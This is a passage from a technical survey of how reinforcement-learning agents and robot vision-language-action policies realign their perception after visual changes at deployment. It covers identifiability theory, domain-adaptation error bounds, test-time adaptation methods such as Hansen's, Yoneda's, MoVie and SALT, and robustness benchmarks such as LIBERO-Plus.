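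On the ring, all six rotations can satisfy the objective about transitions, and only the objective that requires optimal behaviour rules out the five wrong ones. To use that second objective, the agent needs a reward or examples of optimal behaviour in the environment where it must act. Kim and colleagues give their algorithm demonstrations of several tasks from both environments. These need not be paired or run at the same speed, but they must show the tasks done well, and an agent that has just arrived in an unfamiliar environment has only its own unskilled attempts.

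Several tasks narrow the choice further than one, because each additional task excludes correspondences that happened to work for the earlier ones. Suppose the ring had rewards in cells 0 and 3. A list that is off by three would be harmless, because the agent would still stop on a reward. But the same list would fail on a new task with its reward in cell 1.

The theorems also assume that the sets of states and actions are finite, and that the agent can reach any state from any other under every policy. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions weak, but taken literally, the last one fails even on the ring, where a policy can move back and forth between two cells forever. Their experiments went beyond the cases the theorems cover. In three simulated tests with known correspondences, the average error of the learned state map was 17.3 times lower than that of the best competing method.

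One comparison resembles the ring problem. An older method that matches features without demonstrations of shared tasks worked when the viewpoint differed by 30 degrees, but failed when the view was turned by 180 degrees, so that the point (1, 1) appeared at (−1, −1). The second test also had a harder task, tracing letters instead of reaching for a point, so the change in viewpoint may not fully explain the failure.

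### One known match

If a set of demonstrations is too much to ask, perhaps a single match is enough. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, proved a theorem to this effect for translation between two sets of data. The setting has an unknown true map g\* that turns each source point x into a target point y = g\*(x), and the learner sees many x and many y but not which belongs to which. The theorem makes these assumptions:

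- The true map is deterministic, smooth and invertible, so that no information gets lost on the way.
- The map is sparse in a particular sense. For every input coordinate, there is a group of output coordinates that all depend on it and have no other input in common.
- The learner has at least one exact pair, drawn at random from the data.
- A technical regularity condition excludes degenerate cases, such as data confined to a thin slice of the space.

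The learner then picks, from the invertible maps that match the target distribution exactly and pass through the known pair, the one whose outputs depend on as few inputs as possible. With probability one, this is the true map, except perhaps on a set of points with probability zero.

The proof removes the wrong maps in stages. Sparsity leaves only maps that reorder the coordinates and then transform each one separately. Matching the distributions restricts these transformations, because apart from leaving it unchanged, the only smooth way to relabel a single continuous quantity and preserve its distribution is the exchange of opposite ranks described above. With D coordinates, at most 2ᴰ × D! candidates remain. The known pair rules out the rank exchanges, because an exchange leaves only the median unchanged and a random pair almost never falls exactly there. A similar argument excludes the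 reorderings.

For a disc that can lie anywhere on a square table, D is 2 and the eight candidates are the flips and quarter-turns of the square. One image with the disc at a known, off-centre spot is usually enough to tell which candidate is right, but not if the spot is on a line of symmetry, because the flip about that line leaves it in place. The sparsity condition holds if the camera has made a quarter-turn, because each new coordinate depends on one old coordinate, but fails after a turn of 30 degrees, because both new coordinates depend on both old ones.

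In a two-dimensional test, the anchor cut the translation error from 0.83 to 0.17. When the task was to rotate images of handwritten digits by 90 degrees, methods without an anchor or labels often changed the digit itself. Their errors were between 0.60 and 0.81, compared with 0.20 with one anchor. But Shrestha and colleagues needed ten anchors to translate outlines of shoes into rotated photographs. They attribute this to real images being only roughly sparse and to the training procedure not finding the exact optimum. In a test on single-cell measurements, an anchor made a meaningful difference only when combined with the sparsity requirement.

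None of these experiments involves an agent that acts, and the theorem doesn't cover noisy anchors or limited data. Still, providing an anchor requires little of a robot's operator. A robot that begins every shift at its charging dock could supply one by itself, as long as nobody moves the dock. Relational matching can also use anchors when some are available, and *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* points to a version guided by such key points.

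Labels that split the data into groups can also remove the ambiguity. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, require one map to match several distributions at once, such as those of women's faces and men's faces when translating photographs into cartoons. The map is unique if, for any two separate regions of the source space, at least one group is more likely to fall in one than in the other. A relabelling that swaps the two regions would then change that group's distribution. For an agent, the number of steps since the start of the episode could serve as the label. This generalises the uneven start on the ring, and it likewise fails if the starts have changed.

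### When deployment visits states in other proportions

The correct encoder has passed the matching test in every case so far, but it fails when the proportions differ between training and deployment, as with the disc that lay on either side in training but always on the right in deployment. Suppose, for a milder change, that the disc lay on the left in half of the training images and lies there in 80% of the deployment images. The correct encoder outputs "left" for 80% of the new images and so fails the test. An encoder that matches perfectly outputs "left" for only half of them, so in at least 30 of every 100 images it outputs "right" when the disc is on the left, and its total errors could be as high as 70. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) proves in general that if the class proportions differ, perfect matching and zero error on the training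 data guarantee some error on the deployment data.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derived a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching. Let ε_S and ε_T be the shares of wrong answers in the source and target data, Y the correct answer and Z the latent state. With two possible answers,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T))²

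whenever the first distance is at least as large as the second. Better matching makes d(Z_S, Z_T) smaller and so raises the minimum error. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To get the divergence, take the average M of the two distributions, measure how far each lies from M by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the expected logarithm of the ratio of probabilities), and average the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1.

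For proportions of 50/50 and 80/20, the divergence is about 0.073 and the distance about 0.27. If matching is perfect and there are no source errors, the target error is therefore at least ½ × 0.073, or 3.7%. Using the divergence in place of the distance in the formula would wrongly give 0.3%. The correct bound of 3.7% is still far below the 30% from simple counting, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. They also show that it holds with separate encoders for the two environments, so an agent can't avoid the problem by adapting its encoder only for deployment.

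Equal proportions do not guarantee success either. In another of their examples, the source points lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is 1 in the upper half of that range. The target points lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1 in the lower half. Answering 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct for both. But if an encoder shifts both sets onto the range from 0 to 1, they match perfectly while every point has opposite answers in the two environments, so any rule that is always right on the source is always wrong on the target. The lower bound is zero here because the proportions are equal, and the errors come from a reversal like those on the ring.

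Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognise digits across three datasets with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the target set rose for fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source set kept improving. Stopping at the peak would have been best, but they could identify the peak only because they had the target labels.

A further difficulty is that an agent's own behaviour determines which states it visits. The arm that pushes its gripper against the table edge records mostly images of the edge. Training the encoder to match these images to latent states from successful training runs would make it encode the edge as if the gripper were approaching the disc. Using random movements in both environments avoids this error, but does not correct for a change in where the disc lies.

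#### Looser matching and reweighting

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* relaxes exact matching by only limiting how much more common any latent state can be in deployment than in training. For the disc, allowing a factor of 1.6 admits the correct encoder, since 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. But it also admits an encoder that exact matching would have excluded, the one that gets every disc wrong and reports "right" 80% of the time.

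Another approach is to estimate the new proportions first. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) compare how often a classifier gives each answer on the target data with its known pattern of answers on the source data. From this they calculate a weight for each class, which in our example is 1.6 for "left" and 0.4 for "right". They then match the target data to the reweighted source data. Their versions of three existing methods did better than the originals, most clearly when the proportions differed widely.

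The calculation is valid if the latent states within each class have the same distribution in both environments, and if the classifier's pattern of errors on the source data is not degenerate. An agent whose encoder is badly wrong does not meet the first condition. If the encoder places every disc on the wrong side, the agent will count 20% on the left and 80% on the right, compute reversed weights, and then match them perfectly. Reweighting can refine an encoder that is mostly right, but it cannot show whether an encoder is mostly right.

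#### Overlapping support

These repairs all require deployment states to fall within the range covered in training. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows how they can fail otherwise. To adapt its example to the table, suppose a lamp was always on the side opposite the disc in training but is always on the same side as the disc in deployment. An encoder could output either the disc's side or the side opposite the lamp. Both outputs were always right in training, and both are left half the time and right half the time in each environment. In deployment, however, the disc's side is always right and the side opposite the lamp is always wrong. Johansson and colleagues conclude that no method can distinguish the two using the available data.

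Sufficient support excludes such cases. It requires that every situation that occurs in deployment had at least some minimum probability density in training. If the correct answer for a given input has also stayed the same, reweighting the training examples gives a consistent estimate of the deployment error. But new images usually violate sufficient support. Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out that synthetic and real images do not overlap at all. An adapting agent can at most hope that the underlying states overlap, and it needs the correct encoder to check that.

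### What a reward would add

A single reward could show which of the six lists is correct. Suppose the agent receives a 1 in cell 0 and nothing elsewhere. It walks to the right until it receives the 1, which takes at most five moves. The picture in front of it must then be number 0. Each cell without a reward also rules out one of the lists.

A denser reward lets the agent identify its cell faster. If the reward is minus the distance from cell 0, a reward of 0 or −3 identifies the cell immediately. A reward of −1 means the agent is in cell 1 or cell 5, and one move to the right shows which, because the next reward is −2 from cell 1 and 0 from cell 5. The agent cannot resolve differences that never affect the reward, but these do not matter for the task.

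The policies in *Reward as Observation*, which receive only rewards and their own past actions, infer their position in much this way, using a recurrent network to track how the reward responds to each move. In simulation, they reached 95% of the performance of policies with full access to the state when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole on a cart and 70% when driving a car. The driving policy sometimes left the centre of the track briefly, which gave it more information about its position. The same policy then drove in a three-dimensional version of the track without retraining. It was also used to train an image-based policy there, which came close to optimal performance within 70,000 steps.

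A single reward value per step gives a policy limited information about the state. When the point moved in one dimension, the reward-based policy earned 98.7% of the maximum reward, but in six dimensions it earned 57.2%, while a policy that saw the state stayed at 99%. The reward must also vary throughout the space, because a reward that appears only at the goal gives no guidance on the way there. This lack of guidance is tolerable on a ring of six cells, but not on a long road.

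The same paper considers the case where no reward is available at run time but the agent can learn to estimate it from images. With 100,000 images of the pole and cart, an estimator of the full state was so inaccurate that the policy relying on it scored 189, no better than random actions at 193. A policy relying on estimated rewards scored 736, against 836 with true rewards. Evidently, a reward is much easier to estimate from an image than a full state is. However, the reward estimator learned from images of the deployment environment, each labelled with the correct reward, and an agent without reward feedback has no such labels.

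## How much does re-aligning an agent's perception recover?

Only experiments can show how far unlabelled experience corrects an encoder that worked well in training, and two early methods set the pattern for these experiments. Policy Adaptation during Deployment, by Hansen and colleagues, recovered about a sixth of the return that simulated agents lost when the colours changed. Invariance through Latent Alignment, which Yoneda and colleagues first called Invariance through Inference, recovered between a third and 70% of the return lost when the background changed, depending on the agent. Both results come from averages over nine tasks, but the tests differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the methods.

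### Predicting the agent's own actions

The idea behind the 2020 method came from a technique in image recognition called test-time training, according to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Before a classifier identifies what is in an unlabelled test picture, it gets extra training on an artificial task, such as recognising how far the picture has been rotated.

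For agents that control a body, Hansen and colleagues chose inverse dynamics as the artificial task. A small network I, the inverse-dynamics head, receives the latent states before and after a step and predicts the action taken between them. The correct answer is always available, because the agent chose the action itself. The loss is the squared error:

L = ‖aₜ − I(F(oₜ), F(oₜ₊₁))‖²

In the source environment, the encoder learns from two losses at once, the usual reinforcement-learning loss and L multiplied by a weight α. In deployment only L remains, and each time step goes as follows:

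1. The camera delivers a new image.
2. The program makes 32 randomly cropped copies of the latest observations.
3. One gradient step on L adjusts the encoder and the inverse-dynamics head.
4. The frozen policy head chooses the next action from the new latent state.

The agent stores no old images, but the changes to its weights accumulate until the episode ends. Keeping these changes helped the simulated walking agent, which scored 468 with new colours, compared with 441 when the program undid each change after a single step.

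Forward prediction means predicting the next latent state from the present one and the action. If the encoder and the forward model can both change, they can reach zero error by outputting zero for every image, and the latent states then contain no information. Inverse prediction prevents this collapse because, if all latent states are the same, the best possible guess is the average action, and the error stays as large as the variance of the actions. Predicting the next image instead of the next latent state would also prevent it, but Hansen and colleagues considered that extremely hard.

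Inverse dynamics also has a weakness, because an encoder that ignores the disc can still predict the actions perfectly. The gripper's movement does not depend on where the disc lies. Hansen and colleagues expected ignoring such objects to help when they are irrelevant to the task, but here the target disc is ignored in the same way. Any improvement in locating the disc has to come indirectly, through image-processing layers used for both the gripper and the disc.

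### What the 31 improvements amount to

The method improved on the same agent without adaptation in 31 of 36 test environments: 19 of 22 simulated control tests, all four maze tests, five of six tests on a real arm, and three of four simulated tests with altered physics. This total counts all improvements equally, including a rise from 355 to 362 in turning an object with a simulated finger, where scores varied by about 100 points between training runs. Across the nine tasks with new colours, the average return rose from 489 to 532, compared with 755 in the original colours.

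The gains on the real arm were larger. The arm either reached for the disc or pushed a cube onto it, with 25 runs per setting:

| Task and setting | Plain agent | Domain randomisation | Inverse-dynamics training, no adaptation | The same, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, plain table | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach, patterned cloth | 48% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 72% | 76% | 88% | 92% |
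| Push, plain table | 88% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| Push, patterned cloth | 60% | 64% | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 60% | 68% | 72% | 84% |

A difference of four percentage points is a single run. The cloth also increased friction, so its two rows do not measure perception alone.

The last two columns separate the effect of adapting from the effect of training with the extra task, which matters for some of the most striking comparisons. When catching a ball in a cup with distracting objects in view, the adapted agent scored 545 and the plain agent 177, an improvement of 208%. But the agent with inverse-dynamics training scored 482 without adapting, so most of the improvement was present before adaptation.

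Adaptation still helped in six of seven tasks when episodes lasted ten times as long. It raised the walking agent's return by 44% in these longer episodes, compared with 15% at the normal length. In the original colours, where there was nothing to repair, all nine averages fell, but by no more than 25 points.

The maze results are less reassuring. In the maze, the agent collects objects by choosing from a short list of actions. Hansen and colleagues used rotation prediction as the artificial task there, and adaptation raised the score under new lighting from −84 to 312. With inverse dynamics as the task instead, adaptation lowered the score from 239 to −460. It also lowered the score in the unchanged training maze, from 585 to −416.

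Hansen and colleagues suggest that the artificial task must require features that the real task also needs, and they acknowledge that choosing such a task takes prior knowledge. If they had used inverse dynamics as the artificial task in every test, none of the four maze tests would have improved, and the total would have been 27 improvements in 36 tests. A deployed agent without rewards could not have detected the bad choice from its score.

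### Matching the latent states remembered from training

The frozen policy head has learned to use only the old latent states, but predicting actions does not require the new ones to resemble them. Yoneda and colleagues made this resemblance the main objective. Their method needs no extra task during training, so it can start from any agent that divides into an encoder and a policy head.

To prepare, the agent moves at random in the source environment, and its trained encoder turns each image into a latent state of 100 numbers. Two networks then learn the dynamics from the stored latent states and actions. C_fwd predicts the next latent state, and C_inv predicts the action between two latent states. Their weights stay fixed after 100,000 training steps.

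In deployment, the agent again moves at random, recording images and actions. Two objectives then adjust the encoder. One is the dynamics loss:

J_dyn = E[ ‖C_fwd(z, a) − z′‖² + ‖C_inv(z, z′) − a‖² ]

where z and z′ are the encodings of successive deployment images. This resembles Hansen and colleagues' loss with a forward term added, but here the prediction networks are frozen. The encoder can lower the loss only by producing latent states that follow the old rule. Freezing also makes collapse harder, because a constant latent state gives zero forward error only if C_fwd happens to predict no change for every action.

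The other objective matches distributions. A further network, the discriminator D, gives every latent state a score, and training adjusts it to separate stored latent states from new ones:

J_adv = E[D(z_stored)] + E[1 − D(F(o))]

The discriminator's updates raise J_adv and the encoder's updates lower it, with five discriminator updates for each encoder update. Suppose a latent state z is one number, and its distribution has kept its shape but its average has moved from 0 to 3. The method must limit how steeply D can change, since otherwise D could make J_adv arbitrarily large whenever the distributions differ. If D can change by at most 1 per unit of z, the best discriminator is D(z) = −z, which makes J_adv equal to 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. The encoder can then reduce J_adv by lowering its outputs. Once the two distributions coincide, J_adv is 1 for any discriminator.

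The full objective adds the two parts without any weighting:

min over F of [ max over D of J_adv + J_dyn ]

### Nine tasks and a real arm

*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) is a benchmark that adds new colours, camera positions and background images to DeepMind's standard set of simulated control tasks. Yoneda and colleagues used an easier version, changing only one of the three at a time and keeping that change fixed throughout adaptation, whereas the suite normally draws a new one for each episode. A fixed change is a fair model of a robot that stays in one room. But these tests leave out combined changes, which the suite's designers had found especially difficult.

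The table shows the average returns of three kinds of agent under the strongest background change, before and after alignment. SAC is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, while SVEA and DrQ-v2 rely more heavily on altered copies of the training images.

| Task | SAC | SVEA | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 115 → 227 | 490 → 987 | 88 → 386 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 434 → 585 | 446 → 627 | 273 → 322 |
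| Cart-pole, swing-up | 182 → 369 | 269 → 612 | 82 → 247 |
| Cheetah, run | 169 → 248 | 317 → 378 | 100 → 393 |
| Finger, spin | 113 → 192 | 391 → 943 | 207 → 769 |
| Finger, turn | 163 → 146 | 278 → 491 | 268 → 914 |
| Reacher | 179 → 381 | 75 → 624 | 58 → 685 |
| Walker, stand | 330 → 364 | 917 → 999 | 630 → 868 |
| Walker, walk | 242 → 291 | 866 → 924 | 326 → 770 |
| Average | 214 → 311 | 450 → 732 | 226 → 595 |
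| Average with original background | 498 | 852 | 961 |

Alignment recovered 34% of the loss for SAC, 70% for SVEA and 50% for DrQ-v2. SVEA coped best with the new background before adaptation and performed best after it, so preparing an agent in training and adapting it afterwards can work together. The type of change also matters, since alignment for DrQ-v2 recovered about 42% of the loss to new colours but only 12% of the loss to a new camera position.

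Scores varied widely around these averages. DrQ-v2's average of 386 at catching the ball has a standard deviation of 425. On a scale from 0 to about 1,000, that is possible only if some attempts nearly solved the task and others scored close to zero.

Yoneda and colleagues say that where their method does not improve performance, it "does not result in a performance degradation". This is nearly true of the averages. Of the 45 pairs of scores before and after alignment in their detailed results (the 27 above, and 18 for DrQ-v2 with new colours or camera positions), only two fell. SAC's score for turning the object fell from 163 to 146, which means little because that agent had scored only 138 with the original background. DrQ-v2's score for swinging up the pole after a camera change fell from 286 to 234, which is harder to dismiss because its original score of 874 left plenty of room for improvement.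 However, the standard deviation after alignment was 123, so chance could explain the fall. The averages also don't show how many individual runs got worse.

#### Comparison with the earlier method

To compare the two approaches, Yoneda and colleagues trained SAC agents with the inverse-dynamics task that the earlier method requires. These agents averaged 835 in the original environments.

| Change | No adaptation | Hansen and colleagues' method | Yoneda and colleagues' method |
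|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
| Colours | 230 | 271 | 402 |
| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 412 |

Matching distributions did better in every row, but it needed extra data, a collection of random movements from deployment. Hansen and colleagues designed their method to start adapting at the first step. An agent that has to be useful immediately may not have time to move about at random.

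#### The arm at its table

The physical arm from the opening example gave the most impressive result. According to Yoneda, aligning the SVEA agent on random movements of the real arm raised its success rate from 15% to about 90%, measured over 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate after alignment could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 97%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

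An attempt counted as a success if the gripper's tip overlapped the disc in the front camera's image. This is slightly easier than touching the disc, because a tip above or in front of the disc can also overlap it in the image.

The arm usually went to the correct place, so its encoder evidently did not swap left and right for the motionless disc. Neither objective rules out such a swap when discs are equally common on both sides, but the swapped solution is probably much further from the trained encoder than the correct one is.

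### The dynamics term made almost no difference

Yoneda and colleagues introduced the dynamics loss because matched distributions can still pair images with the wrong states. To measure what each part of their method contributes, they removed one part at a time. The scores are averages for DrQ-v2 over nine tasks and five training runs:

| Change | No adaptation | Full method | Without the dynamics loss | Without distribution matching |
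|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

Removing the dynamics loss changed the average scores by at most 13 points, with standard deviations of about 300. Without distribution matching, the agents did worse than unadapted agents. The running cheetah's score fell from 98 to 12 with a new background and from 193 to 4 with new colours.

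According to Yoneda, the failure occurs because the frozen dynamics networks learned only from latent states produced in training. If the encoder's new outputs lie far from those states, the networks' predictions are unreliable, and so are the corrections based on them. The dynamics loss may therefore help only once the distributions of new and training latent states are already close.

Yoneda and colleagues suggest that distribution matching does so well alone because the disturbances may only shift or stretch the whole cloud of latent states, leaving their arrangement intact. If every latent state has moved by the same amount, the transitions between them keep their shape, so moving the cloud back restores every state at once and leaves nothing for the dynamics loss to correct.

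Research on other networks makes this plausible. *NEO* (2025) measured how image corruptions change the latent states of classifiers. Undoing the average shift across all images brought the corrupted latent states much closer to the originals, and further corrections for each class added little. For robot policies, *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) argues that small linear corrections to the vision encoder can restore the original behaviour after a camera change, under certain assumptions. But these corrections used demonstrations, so the paper is evidence that a simple repair exists, but not that an agent without labelled data will find it.

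The ablation changes how we should read the assumption of shared dynamics. In the formal problem, the dynamics connect the old images with the new ones. In these experiments, the loss that enforces this connection contributed almost nothing, and the gains came from matching how often latent states occur. In theory, many wrong encoders could meet that criterion, so its success must depend heavily on the starting point, an encoder that needed only a simple correction.

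Even without the dynamics loss, the method depends indirectly on the dynamics staying the same. The stored latent states and the deployment images both come from random actions, and the same actions lead to the same mix of states only if the environment responds as it did before. If each command now moved the gripper twice as far, the gripper would spend more time near the limits of its range, and distribution matching would alter the encoder to hide this difference, even if each state still looked the same.

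The ablation also does not show that the dynamics loss would be useless against a mirrored image, because the benchmark's backgrounds, colours and camera movements do not test that case.

### Later tests of the same ideas

*MoVie* (Yang, Ze and Xu, 2023) later found the dynamics much more useful. It adapted agents to new camera views using a frozen forward model as the only training signal. It also restricted the corrections by letting two small modules in the encoder's first layers shift, turn or stretch the picture, while the rest of the encoder could change only very slowly.

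Over 11 simulated control tasks and four kinds of camera change, the average return rose from 493 to 656. Success rates rose from 28% to 52% on a simulated robot arm and from 21% to 53% on a simulated hand. Replacing the forward model with inverse dynamics, which made the method very similar to Hansen and colleagues', lowered the average return on the control tasks to 427. On the arm's reaching task with a new fixed view, the frozen forward model raised the success rate from 3% to 85% without the modules and to 95% with them.

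This seems to contradict Yoneda and colleagues' ablation, in which the dynamics loss alone made performance worse. Several differences could explain this. Yang and colleagues' agents learned the encoder and the forward model together while learning the task, so their latent states were easy to predict from the start. Yoneda and colleagues trained their dynamics networks afterwards, on random movements. The encoder's learning rate was also a thousand times smaller in *MoVie* than in Yoneda and colleagues' tests with DrQ-v2. Whether shared dynamics help apparently depends on how well the agent learned them and how much the encoder is allowed to change.

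Even so, *MoVie* made some agents worse. With a moving camera, the standing walker's score fell from 804 to 712.

#### Moving backgrounds

In *RePo*, Zhu, Simchowitz and colleagues (2023) tested latent alignment on three simulated tasks with video playing in the background. They found the added dynamics term "ineffective", which agrees with the ablation. Distribution matching also caused problems, because a badly confused agent, like the arm stuck at the table edge, visits different states than it did in training. They instead required the new latent states to lie within the range of the old ones, without having to match their proportions.

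This looser requirement tended to make all the encodings collapse into a single point within the old range. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added ten trajectories of paired observations from the two environments as anchors. With both the looser requirement and the pairs, their agents nearly regained their original performance within 50,000 steps. Neither was enough alone. Collecting pairs is easy in a simulator, which can replay the same actions from the same starting state. On a real table, someone would have to place the arm and the disc in matching positions.

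Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, left the agent unchanged and placed a new network in front of it to turn cluttered images into clean ones. Training adjusts this network until sequences of cleaned images agree with a world model from the source environment. Training also requires that each cluttered image can be reconstructed from its clean version, because otherwise the network could output plausible images unrelated to the scene. They prove that this objective cannot distinguish between disturbances that produce the same distribution of cluttered observations, which is the same ambiguity as with the ring.

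Their results show how much that ambiguity can cost. On five tasks with difficult video backgrounds, average returns were:

| Method | Rewards in deployment? | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, full method | Yes | 841 |
| Zhou and colleagues, without rewards | No | 317 |
| Hansen and colleagues | No | 159 |
| *MoVie* | No | 58 |
| SVEA, no adaptation | No | 468 |

Without rewards, Zhou and colleagues' method lost more than half its score, though it still scored 769 at spinning an object with a simulated finger. SVEA, which does all its preparation in training, beat every reward-free method on average, but it had the advantage of training on altered images that somewhat resemble the test. *MoVie* did worst, but Yang and colleagues designed it for camera changes, and its modules, which shift and stretch a picture, cannot remove a video from it. The comparison does not include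 Yoneda and colleagues' method.

By 2026, some researchers were avoiding unpaired matching. *UniLatent* (2026), which transfers skills between different robots, renders the same scene with each robot and trains one encoder to map the paired images to the same latent state. It then trains the policy on these latent states. The pairs leave little doubt about which images correspond, but someone has to know the deployment robot in advance.

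### Random data, and when to stop

Both parts of Yoneda and colleagues' method depend on random movements reaching the states that matter. They note that this was easy in many of their simulated environments, because actions could usually be undone and the states varied in only a few ways. They left longer, multi-stage tasks to future work. A robot that must open a drawer and take out a cup will rarely open the drawer by moving at random. If it never does, its records will contain no images of the cup, and the encoder could learn to recognise the cup only by generalising from other images.

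No reward-free objective shows when adaptation has gone far enough. When J_adv reaches 1, the discriminator can no longer separate old latent states from new ones, but the agent may still be heading for the wrong place. An agent without rewards also has no direct way to tell which settings of the method would work better. Yoneda and colleagues, for example, used an encoder learning rate ten times higher for DrQ-v2 than for the other agents.

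Hansen and colleagues used small networks, so it is also unclear how their results carry over to current robot policies. *TTT-VLA* (2026) points out that Hansen and colleagues did not study the method on large pretrained models. Other researchers have since taken up that question, including Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), who warn in *VANE* that an update can change the robot's next actions before anyone knows whether it helped. Their method tests each candidate update on later observations and applies it to the robot's policy only if those observations support it.

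## Can current robot policies and language-model agents adapt from their own deployment data?

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which are far larger than the networks in the early experiments. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and output movements for the robot's arm and gripper. Most also take the robot's joint positions as input. Developers often start with a network pretrained on images and text from the web, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations.

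The demonstrations usually contain no rewards, so the same-task assumption here is that whatever the demonstrator did in a given state is still the right thing to do there. A vision-language network serves as the encoder and an action module as the policy head.

### What visual changes cost without adaptation

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on altered versions of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles everyday objects. They changed one thing at a time and did not let the models adapt. The table shows success rates for some of the models:

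| Model | Original | Camera view | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 87.9% | 90.4% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% |

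The second and third rows show how much a camera on the robot's wrist helps. The test moved only the outside camera, so the wrist camera still delivered familiar images. Some models succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when the outside image was completely black. Part of the apparent robustness therefore comes from the wrist camera, which the test didn't change. RIPT-VLA, whose training included reinforcement learning, lost about as much performance as OpenVLA-OFT.

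Fei and colleagues found that the written instruction, which should determine the task, sometimes had little influence. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well with a blank instruction. When the experimenters asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success rates fell nearly to zero, and the robot still tended to go for the soup. Each training scene had always come with the same task, so the model could learn to act on the scene alone, and correcting the camera image would not fix that.

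Newer models are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a model that succeeded in 87.8% of attempts across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. Its closest competitor, π0.5, reached 85.7%. When the arm started from an unusual position, the new model succeeded in 96.2% of attempts, while none of the ten models tested in 2025 had exceeded 50.3%. Changes of viewpoint remain a weakness.

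However, π0.5 did much worse on *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that disturbs the same LIBERO tasks in 22 ways and at three strengths. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 97% to 63%, the best result among seven models. Some of the disturbances, such as delayed commands, change more than appearance, but covering part of the image did the most damage, leaving the models with a third of their original success on average. With motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its original success at the mildest setting and 0.5% at the strongest, whereas another model, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% throughout. A single robustness score can therefore change greatly with the tester's choice of disturbances.

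In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy with no pretraining. Visual changes lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 7.7 points on one-armed tasks and 9.9 points on two-armed tasks, compared with about 29 points on both for ACT. They suspect that pretraining on web images and a larger vision encoder explain the difference. But π0.5's success rate also had less room to fall, since under normal conditions it was only 21% on one-armed tasks and 13% on two-armed tasks, compared with 29% and 45% for ACT.

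### Learning from an unfinished plan

Vision-language-action models usually plan several movements at once, in a sequence called an action chunk. SmolVLA, a small open model, plans 50 movements but carries out only the first 8 before it processes a new image and plans again. The remaining 42 movements cover the same moments as the first 42 movements of the next chunk.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* uses this overlap in a method called SALT, short for Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories. Suppose the camera image becomes blurred between two chunks. The new chunk is based on a blurred image, but the leftover movements are based on a clear one. In 1,000 simulated cases, the leftover was about half as far as the new chunk from the plan that the policy would have made with a clear view. It can therefore serve as a training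 target. Once adaptation has started, each round goes as follows:

1. The policy receives the current image, and the program retrieves the leftover Y from the previous chunk.
2. Five gradient steps adjust the policy so that the current image leads to a plan closer to Y.
3. The adjusted policy produces a new chunk from the same image.
4. The robot carries out the first 8 movements, and the other 42 become the next target.

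The adjustments accumulate until the episode ends, and the program then discards them.

The training loss is the one that SmolVLA already uses to learn from demonstrations. The model generates a plan by starting from random noise ε and removing the noise gradually. To train it, the program mixes the target with noise,

X = (1 − τ) Y + τ ε

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the network v has to work out the direction from the target to the noise:

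L = ‖v(X, τ, o) − (ε − Y)‖²

Here o consists of the blurred image, the instruction and the joint positions. The methods of Hansen and colleagues and of Yoneda and colleagues changed the encoder, but SALT leaves it frozen. It adjusts 2,560 scaling factors in the action module, which affect how that module uses the encoded image. Each factor can shrink by at most 14% or grow by at most 16%, so a bad target can do only limited damage to the weights.

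#### Results in simulation

The simulated tests used ten long LIBERO tasks and five kinds of severe image corruption, such as blur and fog. The corruption began partway through each episode and lasted until the end. SALT raised the average success rate of SmolVLA from 43.9% to 53.2%, and that of GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, from 58.7% to 66.0%. Without corruption, the two models succeeded in 71.5% and 81.5% of attempts, so SALT recovered about a third of the drop for each.

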